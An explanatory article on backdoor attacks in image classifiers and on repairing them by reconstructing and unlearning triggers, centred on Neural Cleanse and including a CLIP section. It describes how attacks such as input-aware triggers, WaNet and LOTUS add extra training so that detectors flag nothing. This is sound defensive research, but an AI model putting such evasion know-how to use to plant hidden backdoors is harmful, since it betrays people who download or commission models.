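# When unlearning a reconstructed trigger leaves the real backdoor working

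## How a backdoor is removed by reconstructing its trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a trigger they chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The risk falls mainly on people who download model weights from a public repository or pay another company to train a model for them.

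A defender who suspects that a model has a backdoor but lacks the data or money to train a new one can try to repair it. A common repair starts with trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion, which searches for a change to the input that makes the model give many different inputs the same label. Unlearning then fine-tunes the model on inputs that carry the reconstructed trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger. Because the defender has never seen the planted trigger, the search may find a different pattern. Unlearning that pattern sometimes disables the planted trigger as well, but sometimes leaves it working.

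### A white square in the corner

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the usual example of a trigger is a small white square. An attacker paints a 3×3 white patch into the bottom-right corner of some of the 32×32-pixel training images and changes their labels to "airplane". A network trained on both the altered and unaltered images learns to recognise ordinary objects, but also to label any image with the patch "airplane".

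*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this way of poisoning a training set, and the patch attack is still called BadNets. The paper's triggers were a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner for handwritten digits, and a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a Post-it note for traffic signs. The 3×3 white square is a later convention, and the example command in BackdoorBench, a public library of attacks and defences, generates it. Details vary between papers. For example, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses a 3×3 patch of random pixels at a randomly chosen but fixed place, and also calls that BadNets.

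The attack works well on both digits and traffic signs. For the digits, Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 pairs of a source digit and a false label. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the false label. For the traffic signs, the network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

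A trigger can be treated as a function *T* that turns an input *x* into a triggered input *T(x)*. For the white square, *T* overwrites nine pixels and leaves the rest alone. *T* specifies the square's position as well as its colour. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) found that moving a 3×3 trigger by two or three pixels cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. An attacker doesn't have to use a patch. *T* could also tint the whole picture, bend it slightly, or add a different pattern to every image. Gu and colleagues go further and allow the trigger to be any property of an input that a yes-or-no function can test.

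The class to which the backdoor sends triggered inputs is the target label, *t*. Two numbers then describe a backdoored model *f*. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, counted only over inputs whose true label *y* is something else:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[\,f(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\,\big]$$

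ASR is measured only on images from outside the target class. Otherwise, on a test set with ten equal classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% simply by labelling the target class correctly. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) therefore puts the trigger on test images from the non-target classes. As an example of typical values, *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) reports an ASR of 99.97% and a clean accuracy of 93.73% for a 3×3 checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A good repair brings the ASR close to zero and leaves clean accuracy roughly where it was.

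### Searching the model for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the repair that later work builds on and attacks. It combines a search for the trigger, a test for which label the attacker targeted, and a fine-tuning step. The method is old for this field, but researchers still use it, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) takes it as the representative of trigger reconstruction. The defender needs the trained model, some computing power and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned training data, so *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classes Neural Cleanse as a post-training defence.

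The idea behind the search is that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Normally it takes a lot of repainting to turn any image whatever, be it a dog or a truck or a frog, into something the model calls an airplane. If the model contains a backdoor to "airplane", a few pixels suffice. Write δ for the smallest change that sends all images to a given label, and |*T*| for the size of the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues then expect

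$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

The left-hand inequality is nearly true by definition, because if the planted trigger sends every image to *t*, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than that trigger. The right-hand inequality depends on two assumptions that may not hold, namely that the attacker chose a small trigger and that no clean label has a small shortcut of its own. Neither inequality implies that the smallest change is the planted trigger, and any smaller pattern that works will satisfy the formula better.

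To run the search, Neural Cleanse needs a way to write down candidate triggers. It uses a mask *m* and a pattern Δ:

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

The pattern is a full-size image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask assigns each pixel position a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 replaces the original pixel with the pattern's pixel, 0 keeps the original, and values in between mix the two. The white square fits this form exactly, with a mask of 1 on nine pixels and 0 elsewhere. Intermediate values are allowed mainly so that the optimiser can follow the gradient and change the mask in small steps.

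For one candidate label *y*ₜ, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here *X* is the defender's set of clean images. The first term is the classification loss (cross-entropy) with the candidate label in place of the true one, so it falls as the model assigns that label to more images. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, so it grows with each pixel the trigger covers. Without the second term, the search for a trigger for the airplane label could paint a complete airplane over each image.

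A large weight λ gives a tiny mask that flips too few images, while a small λ gives one that flips every image but covers half the picture. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during optimisation so that the mask flips more than 99% of the clean images, and they report that detection does not depend much on the exact threshold.

The second term penalizes the sum of the mask values, so the search tends to find small, solid patches, whatever trigger the attacker planted. A 3×3 white square has a penalty of 9. A faint pattern spread over a whole 32×32 image, with a mask value of only 0.1 at each pixel, has a penalty of about 102, even though a human viewer may not notice it.

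### Which label, if any

The defender does not yet know whether the model contains a backdoor or which label to suspect, so Neural Cleanse repeats the optimisation for every label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, this took Wang and colleagues 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total. They cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping early on labels that looked unpromising.

The search produces one mask for every label, and almost all of those labels were never attacked. Finding a working pattern for a label is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found patterns with a high success rate for any class, backdoored or clean, and the one for "airplane" on CIFAR-10 looked like an airplane. Neural Cleanse instead relies on size as evidence, looking for a mask that is abnormally small compared with the others.

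The test looks for unusually small masks using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values do not distort. The defender takes the median of all the mask sizes, finds how far each mask size is from it, and multiplies the median of those distances by 1.4826. For normally distributed data, this constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. If the index exceeds 2 and the mask is smaller than the median, the test flags the label as a backdoor target.

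A backdoored traffic-sign classifier that comes with the published code shows the arithmetic. It has 43 labels, so the search returns 43 masks. Their median size is 64.47, and the deviation, with the constant already included, is 13.24. The smallest mask belongs to label 33 and measures 16.12, roughly the equivalent of sixteen fully overwritten pixels. Its index is

$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} \approx 3.65$$

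which is well above 2, and label 33 is the only label that the test flags. Run backwards, the same numbers give the cut-off: in this model a mask has to measure less than about 38 (64.47 minus twice 13.24) to count as suspicious. So the line does not sit at a fixed size. It depends on how hard it is to reach the clean labels, which varies with the model and the data.

### Teaching the model to ignore the find

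The mask and pattern for the flagged label make up the reconstructed trigger. Wang and colleagues take a 10% sample of the original clean training data, stamp the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, and leave all the labels correct. For example, a stop sign with the pattern in its corner keeps the label "stop sign". They then fine-tune the model on this set for one pass.

Unlearning reverses the poisoning, in which the attacker's images paired the trigger with one false label. The defender retrains the model on images that carry the reconstructed trigger but have their correct labels. Because these labels vary, the trigger no longer predicts any particular one, and training pushes the model to ignore it. Unlike methods that delete suspicious neurons, unlearning doesn't require the defender to choose which weights to change, because training determines that. In the six backdoored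 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the attack success rate of the planted trigger fell from above 97% to 6.70% or less.

### Two assumptions

That result depends on two things which the procedure itself does not check.

One assumption is that the planted trigger has a form the search allows. A mask and a pattern can express a fixed patch that is the same on every image. They cannot express a trigger that warps the image or changes from one image to another, and the size penalty works against large or faint triggers. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) adds that Neural Cleanse assumes an attack on a single label. Even *BadNets* included an attack that violated this assumption, with a trigger that made the network classify each digit as the next one up. Other kinds of defence make similar assumptions, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks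 and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts them by the type of trigger they assume. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes Neural Cleanse as effective on patches but prone to missing blended and warped triggers.

The other assumption, transfer, is that unlearning the reconstructed trigger also lowers the ASR of the planted one. This is trivially true if the two triggers are identical, but they rarely are. Even for plain white squares, Wang and colleagues recovered masks that were smaller than the originals, with a few pixels missing and, on colour images, many pixels that were not white. They suggest that the network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty then removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. So the repair nearly always unlearns an approximation, and the question is how rough it can be before unlearning it no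 longer lowers the planted trigger's ASR.

The two assumptions can fail separately. Unlearning the reconstructed trigger can disable a planted trigger whose form the search doesn't allow, because the two happen to rely on the same parts of the network. A search built for patches can miss an ordinary patch, because gradient descent sometimes settles in a poor local minimum, as *Pick your Poison* also points out.

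### Four ways to fail

If the outlier test flags no label, the defender concludes that the model is clean and never starts unlearning. A large trigger can cause this. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect the backdoor once the white square grew beyond 14×14 pixels. *Checkerboard* (2026) gets the same result with a faint pattern over the entire image, and attributes it to the mask penalty, which favors small, local triggers. *Low-ASR Backdoors* deliberately weakens the backdoor after planting it. Reconstruction then no longer finds a small mask, although the model still responds to the trigger to some extent.

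*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) proves that the test can never flag a model with two classes, so an attacker needs no trick to evade it on such a model. The median of two mask sizes is their midpoint, so both masks lie equally far from it, and the median distance is that same distance. The ratio of each mask's distance to the median distance is therefore always 1, and dividing by 1.4826 gives an index of 0.67, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

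*The wrong label is flagged.* In this case, the defender fine-tunes the model on a pattern that leads to a label the attacker never used. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), the trigger worked only on images of one source class and sent them to label 7. Neural Cleanse flagged labels 0, 1 and 2. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that flips images of every class, and the planted trigger flipped only one, so label 7 did not stand out.

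*DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports a case in which the search singled out a label that was not the backdoor's target. The backdoor is in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and it responds to a combination of small patches in different places. Even with the search restricted to small areas, the most anomalous label was "pencil sharpener", with an index of 3.05. The pattern recovered for that label flipped 0.03% of images, so a defender who tested it before training on it would at least notice that the reconstruction had failed.

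False alarms do less harm when the true target is also flagged. On the face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues flagged the true target and 23 clean labels. Patching those clean labels reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%.

The search can find the correct target label but reconstruct a different trigger from the one the attacker planted. This happened to Wang and colleagues with two face-recognition models backdoored by the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons inside the network. In one model, the planted trigger was a square with a mask size of 3,481, while the reconstructed trigger had a mask size of 311 and appeared in a different part of the image. The detection counts as a success because the label is correct, and fine-tuning may well stop the reconstructed trigger from working. The planted square stops working only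 if the effect of that fine-tuning transfers to it, which a defender who does not have the square cannot measure directly.

*The search finds one trigger of several.* Each run of the search returns a single mask and pattern per label, but an attacker can plant more. Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers in a traffic-sign model, in different positions but with the same target label, and one run identified and patched only one of them. The triggers can also lead to different labels. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) planted backdoors to labels 0, 1 and 2, and Neural Cleanse flagged only 0 and 2. Patching those two would leave the backdoor to label 1 working.

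## Why unlearning an imperfect copy sometimes works

In all six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues examined, the reconstructed trigger (the copy) had a smaller mask than the planted trigger. On handwritten digits, the planted square had a mask size of 16 and the copy had 12.00. On PubFig, a set of celebrity faces, the sizes were 576 and 171.11. The gap was widest in Trojan Square, the Trojan Attack model with a square trigger, where the copy's mask was less than a tenth the size of the planted trigger's.

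Even so, each copy sent more than 97.5% of images to the target label, slightly more than the planted triggers did, as expected from a search that optimises for this. *UNICORN* (2023), a search that also covers triggers other than patches, likewise recovered patterns that set off the backdoor and resembled the planted trigger without matching it. So a backdoor responds to a range of patterns, including some that may look nothing like the planted trigger.

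### Different pixels, overlapping neurons

Wang and colleagues checked whether the two triggers have the same effect inside the network. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer, which feeds the final decision, by how much more strongly each responds to triggered images than to clean ones. The top 1% were enough to run the backdoor, because the attack still worked with every other neuron in the layer set to zero.

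They then averaged the activation of these top neurons over 1,000 images. In the traffic-sign model, the average was 42.86 on clean images, 304.05 with the planted trigger and 270.11 with the copy. The copy therefore produced 87% of the planted trigger's increase. The copies produced 68% to 85% of the increase in the other three BadNets models, but only 40% and 45% in the two Trojan Attack models.

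An average over one set of neurons can hide a difference, because the copy may also activate neurons that the planted trigger does not. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues picked the top 1% of neurons separately for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. A ratio of 1 means the two triggers rely on the same neurons. The ratio was 0.892 for the traffic-sign model and 0.104 for Trojan Square.

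### What clean images do on their own

In the repair experiment, Wang and colleagues compared unlearning the copy with unlearning the planted trigger, which a real defender cannot do, and with fine-tuning each model on only clean images. All the success rates below are for the planted trigger.

| Model | Mask size, planted / copy | Neuron overlap | ASR before repair | ASR after unlearning the copy | ASR after unlearning the planted trigger | ASR after clean images only |
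|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 / 12.00 | 0.807 | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 / 14.71 | 0.892 | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 / 22.79 | 0.583 | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 / 171.11 | 0.775 | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 / 311.24 | 0.104 | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
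| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 / 574.24 | 0.117 | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the four BadNets models, training on clean images alone barely weakens the backdoor, so most of the reduction came from unlearning the reconstructed trigger. On digits and traffic signs, this worked about as well as unlearning the planted trigger, which is good evidence that unlearning the copy transfers to the real trigger.

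In the Trojan Attack models, by contrast, training on clean images alone cut the ASR to 10.91% for Trojan Square and to zero for Trojan Watermark, so most or all of the repair would have happened without any copy. Unlearning a copy a tenth of the right size and in the wrong place brought Trojan Square's ASR down to 3.70%, which would be the table's best evidence for rough copies if the last column didn't show the effect of clean images alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack depends on a few heavily retuned neurons, which a little ordinary training resets, whereas BadNets poisoning changes all the layers.

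They also tried pruning, a repair that involves no training, and here the copy's poor match to the planted trigger did affect the result. Pruning ranks neurons by their response to the copy and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons brought the ASR of both triggers to nearly zero. In Trojan Square, pruning the same share left the copy's ASR at 10.1% and the planted trigger's at 87.3%, so a defender who could test only the copy would have thought the repair had mostly worked.

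A filter based on the copy had the same problem. It rejects inputs that strongly activate the neurons the copy activates most. When set to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.63% of images with the planted trigger in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

Among the four BadNets models, the ASR that remains after unlearning the copy follows the neuron overlap more closely than the size of the copy. The YouTube Face copy has 91% of the planted trigger's mask size but the lowest overlap, and it leaves the highest ASR. The digit copy is missing a quarter of the mask and leaves an ASR of 0.57%. Four models trained on different data are weak evidence, and the YouTube Face layer has only 160 neurons, so its top 1% is one or two neurons. Still, it makes sense that the match inside the network should matter more than the match in pixels, as a small calculation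 shows.

### Transfer as a question of direction

In this section, an image's features are the vector of its activations in the second-to-last layer. The final layer is linear, so the target label's score is the product of these features and a vector of weights *w*, plus a constant. If the planted trigger shifts every image's features by the same vector *d*, it raises the target label's score by *w·d*. The backdoor fires if this rise exceeds the correct label's lead over the target label on the clean image. The copy shifts the features by a different vector, *d′*, and raises the score by *w·d′*.

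Unlearning has to lower the copy's score by some amount Δ. Many changes to the weights would do this, and the smallest one subtracts a multiple of *d′*:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \Delta\,\frac{d'}{|d'|^2}$$

Any change perpendicular to *d′* would leave the copy's score alone and only make the edit larger. With these new weights, the planted trigger's score falls by

$$\Delta\,\frac{d\cdot d'}{|d'|^2}$$

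The fraction multiplying Δ measures the transfer. It is 1 if the two shifts are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case unlearning the copy completely does not weaken the planted trigger. If the shifts point in broadly opposite directions, the fraction is negative and unlearning the copy strengthens the planted trigger. The fraction can exceed 1 when the copy's shift points in nearly the same direction as the planted trigger's but is shorter.

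In an invented example with fixed features, the target weights are (3, 1), the threshold is 4 and the planted shift is (2, 0). The planted trigger raises the target score by 3×2 + 1×0 = 6, so its margin over the threshold is 6 − 4 = +2.

Suppose one search returns a copy with the shift (1, 2) and another returns one with the shift (1.5, 0.5). Each copy raises the target score by 5 and so has a margin of +1. The defender can't tell them apart by their effect on the output. Unlearning lowers either copy's margin from +1 to −1, so Δ is 2.

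| Copy's shift *d′* | *d·d′* | \|*d′*\|² | Weights after unlearning | Fall in planted trigger's score | Planted trigger's final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 5 | (2.6, 0.2) | 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 | +1.2 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2.5 | (1.8, 0.6) | 2 × 3/2.5 = 2.4 | −0.4 |

Unlearning the copy (1, 2) leaves the backdoor working, while unlearning (1.5, 0.5) removes it. In both cases, the defender sees a copy that used to work and now fails by a margin of 1. The angle between the copy's shift and the planted one differs, at about 63 degrees for (1, 2) and 18 degrees for (1.5, 0.5), but measuring it requires the planted trigger.

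In a real network, fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers too, so *d* and *d′* change during the repair. The trigger also doesn't shift every image by the same amount, and the clean images in the training set push the weights towards values that preserve accuracy. The formula therefore can't predict an ASR, but it does explain how two copies with the same success rate can lead to opposite results.

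### Pushing past the point where the copy fails

Besides finding a better copy, the defender can increase Δ, the amount by which unlearning lowers the copy's margin. With the copy (1, 2), the planted margin falls by two fifths of Δ. Bringing it from +2 to zero therefore takes a Δ of 5, which lowers the copy's own margin from +1 to −4. The copy stops working well before that, so a defender who stops unlearning as soon as the copy fails will stop too early.

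Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, where they repaired backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They reconstructed triggers with DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent any image in much the same way. The planted trigger's ASR kept falling after the reconstructed one's had reached zero, so they kept strengthening the repair, typically for ten more steps, stopping early if clean accuracy fell below a set limit.

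Both repairs they compared depend on transfer in the same way as unlearning by fine-tuning on correct labels, though neither uses that method. One, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse at giving the target label to images that carry the copy. The other, TBAR, first strengthens the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on images with the copy and the target label. It records how the weights changed, then subtracts a multiple of that change from the original weights.

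The result depended heavily on the repair method. One planted trigger, known as Blended, was a layer of noise over the whole image. In the smaller of two CLIP models, gradient ascent on the reconstructed trigger left Blended with an ASR of 76.40%, while TBAR left it with 0.90%. In the larger model, the figures were 99.93% and 1.20%. Gradient ascent can remove this backdoor, since it brought the ASR in the larger model to 0.00% when Abdelraheem and colleagues used the planted trigger instead of the reconstruction. They attribute TBAR's stability to moving the weights along a single fixed direction, whereas repeated gradient ascent can make changes that have little to do with the backdoor.

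Other evidence suggests that the direction is a real property of the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues computed a TBAR weight change on a model trained on ImageNet and subtracted it from models trained on other datasets but poisoned with the same kind of trigger. For a square patch, this cut the ASR from 99.93% to 0.02% on CIFAR-100, and from 91.20% to 0.99% on SUN397, where the backdoor led to a different label. However, these tests used the planted trigger, so they don't show how closely a reconstructed copy must match it for unlearning to work.

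The CLIP results also have limits. Stronger unlearning reduces clean accuracy, which fell from 61.39% to 55.56% when the copy was used to remove Blended from the smaller model. Training on clean images can also account for part of the drop in ASR, as it did in the Trojan Attack models. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs cut the ASR of a warping trigger in the smaller model to 0.05%, lower than TBAR achieved with the copy, although clean accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points. TBAR's worst result with a copy was an ASR of 15.28% in the larger model, for a plain square patch, the kind of trigger that a search for small patterns should suit best.

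### Do closer copies repair better?

*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) claims that when the defender knows the target class, unlearning brings the ASR below 30% even with randomly generated images as the triggers. But it also claims that closer reconstructions lead to better repairs, so an accurate copy may still be worth the computing time.

Sun and colleagues make the claim about random images only in parentheses and ran no experiment to test it. They cite *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which reports no test with random images either. If anything, Liu and colleagues suggest the opposite, since they call the similarity between the planted and the recovered trigger the "footstone" of effective unlearning.

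Their results also make the 30% figure hard to believe as a general rule. On four image datasets, they compared several repairs of models backdoored by BadNets, the Trojan Attack, and IMC, a stronger attack that borrows techniques from adversarial examples. Fine-tuning with recovered triggers left an ASR of about 7% to 20% for BadNets, but 53% to 78% for the other two. If triggers recovered from the model itself leave the ASR above 50%, random images are unlikely to do better. As with CLIP, much depended on the repair method. Liu and colleagues' own method, which applies gradient ascent to recovered triggers and penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images, left an ASR below 14% in every case.

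Wang and colleagues nearly disabled the Trojan Attack with clean images, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it survived fine-tuning that included recovered triggers. Wang and colleagues used two face-recognition models released by the attack's inventors. Liu and colleagues used a smaller network and much smaller images, and gave each defence only a small set of clean data. The fragility Wang and colleagues saw may be due more to those two models than to the attack itself.

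Even if the attack success rate really did fall to 30% with random images, the experiment would need a control. The same fine-tuning on clean images might have produced the same fall, which would mean the random images contributed nothing. A rate of 30% would also not be a successful repair, since the attacker would still get the chosen label almost one time in three.

Sun and colleagues have data that support the claim that unlearning a closer copy repairs the model better. They reconstructed triggers for six combinations of attack and dataset, measured the average pixel difference between each copy and the planted trigger, and then unlearned the copy. The planted trigger's remaining ASR rose with each increase in pixel difference, from 0.04% for the closest copy to 0.10%, 0.13%, 0.22%, 2.17% and 2.60%.

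This evidence also consists of just six points, each from a different combination of attack and dataset. The two worst copies, with pixel differences of 0.2290 and 0.2897, are both of a sine-wave pattern that covers the whole image. Such a trigger may be harder to unlearn however good the copy is. Without those two, the ASR left after unlearning ranges only from 0.04% to 0.22%, too narrow a range to support much of a conclusion. In any case, the two claims could both be true, because one is about getting the ASR below 30% and the other is about differences below 3%.

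Sun and colleagues also ran three other search methods on the same backdoored models and measured the resulting copies. For a coloured square on face images, the pixel difference was 0.0708 with their own method, 0.1534 with Neural Cleanse, 0.4994 with MESA and 0.5585 with GangSweep. However, they attempted repairs using only their own reconstructions. Unlearning each of the four copies from the same model would have been a better test, because it would have kept the attack and the data constant and changed only the copy. Such a test should also compare the copies' effects on the features, since a copy can be close in pixels and still shift the features in the wrong direction.

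## Triggers that change with each input: sample-specific patterns and warping

So far, the planted trigger has mostly been a fixed pattern, and the reconstructed trigger a copy of varying accuracy. An attacker can instead compute the trigger from each image, so that a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a truck are altered differently. The defender then has no single pattern to copy. A search for one may still succeed, and a repair may still remove the backdoor, depending on how the attacker trained the model.

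### What one mask and one pattern cannot express

Neural Cleanse mixes each pixel only with the pattern's pixel at the same place, so the new value never depends on neighbouring pixels. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 in two images, but the pixel to its right is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. A warp that moves the picture half a pixel to the left averages each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0.3 in the first image and 0.7 in the second. No single mask and pattern can do this, because they would give the pixel the same new value in both images.

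Patches that differ from image to image cause another difficulty. A mask and a pattern can express each triggered image on its own, but the search must find one pair that works on all the defender's images. Suppose an attacker sorts images into *k* equally common kinds, gives each kind its own patch, and trains the network to respond only when the patch matches the kind. Any one patch then works on only 1/*k* of the images, or 25% with four kinds, but Neural Cleanse requires a mask that flips more than 99%. The mask may have to grow until it is about as large as the masks for clean labels, in which case the outlier test flags nothing.

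The example depends on the network responding to a patch only when it appears on the image it was generated for. If the network also responds to patches generated for other images, one fixed patch works on every image, and the search can find that patch however the attacker generated the triggers.

### A pattern generated for each image

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a generator network together with the classifier. The generator takes a clean image and returns a trigger for that image. A term in the training loss penalises the generator for producing similar triggers for dissimilar images.

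Nguyen and Tran train the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was generated for. In a tenth of the training cases, they stamp an image with its own pattern and give it the target label. In another tenth, which they call the cross-trigger mode, they stamp an image with a pattern generated for a different image and keep the correct label.

When each image carried its own pattern, the attack succeeded on 99.54% of handwritten digits (MNIST), 99.32% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.84% of traffic signs (GTSRB). With a pattern taken from another image, the networks still classified 95.25%, 88.16% and 96.80% of images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 variant, classified 94.65% of clean images correctly. A pattern from another image therefore lowered its accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points and triggered the backdoor on at most 12% of images.

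Neural Cleanse gave all three models an anomaly index below 2, so it flagged no label and no repair would follow.

Nguyen and Tran also trained a CIFAR-10 model without the cross-trigger mode. The generator still produced a pattern for each image, and the attack worked as well as before. But accuracy on images carrying another image's pattern fell to about 10%, because almost any pattern worked on almost any image. The anomaly index was 9.43, so varying the pattern hid the backdoor only when the network had also learned to ignore mismatched patterns.

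### Noise that carries a hidden string

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, borrow a technique for hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target label, and returns an image that looks nearly the same. The string is the same for every image, but the faint noise that encodes it depends on the image. The attacker only needs to alter training data, not control the training.

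Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and trained a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and 100% of the time on faces of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M. Neural Cleanse recovered square-like patterns for two attacks that use a white square, one solid and one nearly transparent. For the hidden string, they report a lower anomaly index and recovered patterns they call "meaningless". They conclude that the defence fails because it assumes one trigger for all images.

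Another of their experiments makes this explanation doubtful for the faces. They added the noise computed for one image to another image. This set off the backdoor only 23.3% of the time on ImageNet, but 98.1% of the time on the faces. So a typical noise pattern from one face works on nearly all the others, and a fixed trigger does exist. Li and colleagues suggest the noise carries over because faces share most of their features. The search probably had trouble with these models because the noise covers the whole image, which the penalty on mask size discourages.

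Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2024) got a different result on CIFAR-10 in *LOTUS*. They report that Neural Cleanse and two other searches, Pixel and ABS, were effective against Li and colleagues' attack but not against the input-aware one. Differences in setup could explain this. Li and colleagues used 224×224-pixel images and a backdoor that sent every class to the target label. Cheng and colleagues used 32×32 images and a backdoor that sent one source class to one target class, and they gave each search 100 clean images from that source class. A pattern that only has to work on one class is easier to find, but a real defender would not know which class to start from.

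Where the search does flag the right label, the repair again depends on transfer, here from the recovered pattern to the planted noise.

### Warping the image

A few months after the input-aware attack, the same two researchers published *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), an attack that warps the image without adding a pattern. The attacker places a 4×4 grid of control points over the image, shifts each point by a small random amount, and interpolates smoothly between the shifts. Each pixel of the triggered image takes its colour from a slightly displaced spot in the original. The attacker draws the random shifts once and uses them for every image.

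The warp is therefore the same for every image, but the pixel values it changes depend on the image. A plain blue sky looks the same after warping, while the edge of a traffic sign moves. This may be why Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench classes WaNet's trigger as both static and sample-specific. The attack succeeded on at least 98.78% of images in each of four datasets. Forty people who had learned how the attack works mistook 38.6% of the warped traffic signs for unwarped ones.

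With ordinary poisoning, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the pattern it found for "airplane" was a scatter of points, much smaller than the airplane-like shape it found in a clean model. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp. The search found the right label, but its pattern looked nothing like the planted trigger. Unlearning the points might still have worked quite well, since the network seems to have relied on the same artefacts, but Nguyen and Tran did not try it.

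They instead changed the attack by adding what they call the noise mode. A fifth of the training images receive a randomly altered version of the warp and keep their correct labels, so the network has to learn the exact warp. The anomaly index then fell below 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was lower than for a clean model. The reconstructed pattern for "airplane" again looked much like the one from a clean model. A defender who unlearned it anyway would be training the network against ordinary features of airplanes, a problem that also arises with natural shortcuts.

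### Different triggers for different groups

LOTUS, Cheng and colleagues' own attack, divides the images of one source class into groups (four in their experiments) and gives each group its own coloured patch. A mask and a pattern can express any of these patches, but the defender's images come from all four groups. With ordinary poisoning, this mix of groups did not help the attacker, because every patch worked on every group. Training the network to ignore single wrong patches was not quite enough, because combinations of patches still worked and a search can paint several at once. Cheng and colleagues then trained against pairs of patches as well, and Neural Cleanse flagged no label. A defender who happened to search on images from only one group might find that group's patch, but would still have three more to remove.

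The three attacks that evade the search all include this kind of extra training. For CIFAR-10, its effect on the anomaly index was as follows:

| Attack | Images that keep their correct labels in the extra training | Index without it | Index with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | Images with another image's pattern | 9.43 | below 2 |
| WaNet | Images with an altered warp | above 2 | below 2 |
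| LOTUS | Images with a wrong patch | 5.338 | 2.161 |
| LOTUS | Images with a wrong patch or a pair of patches | 5.338 | 1.156 |

Li and colleagues' attack has no such step, which fits with its noise carrying over between faces and with other researchers' searches catching it.

### When no repair takes place

All these results are about detection. Nguyen and Tran ran the search on their input-aware and WaNet models and compared the anomaly index with the threshold, but did not unlearn anything. Li and colleagues also judged Neural Cleanse by its anomaly index. Cheng and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with other detectors, and in their main experiments tested repairs with methods that do not reconstruct a trigger.

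So the experiments show a detection miss. The planted trigger keeps its attack success rate of around 99% because nobody has tried to lower it. In a repair miss, the planted trigger still works after unlearning. To show that, an experiment would have to unlearn the pattern found for the true target label even when the outlier test had not flagged it.

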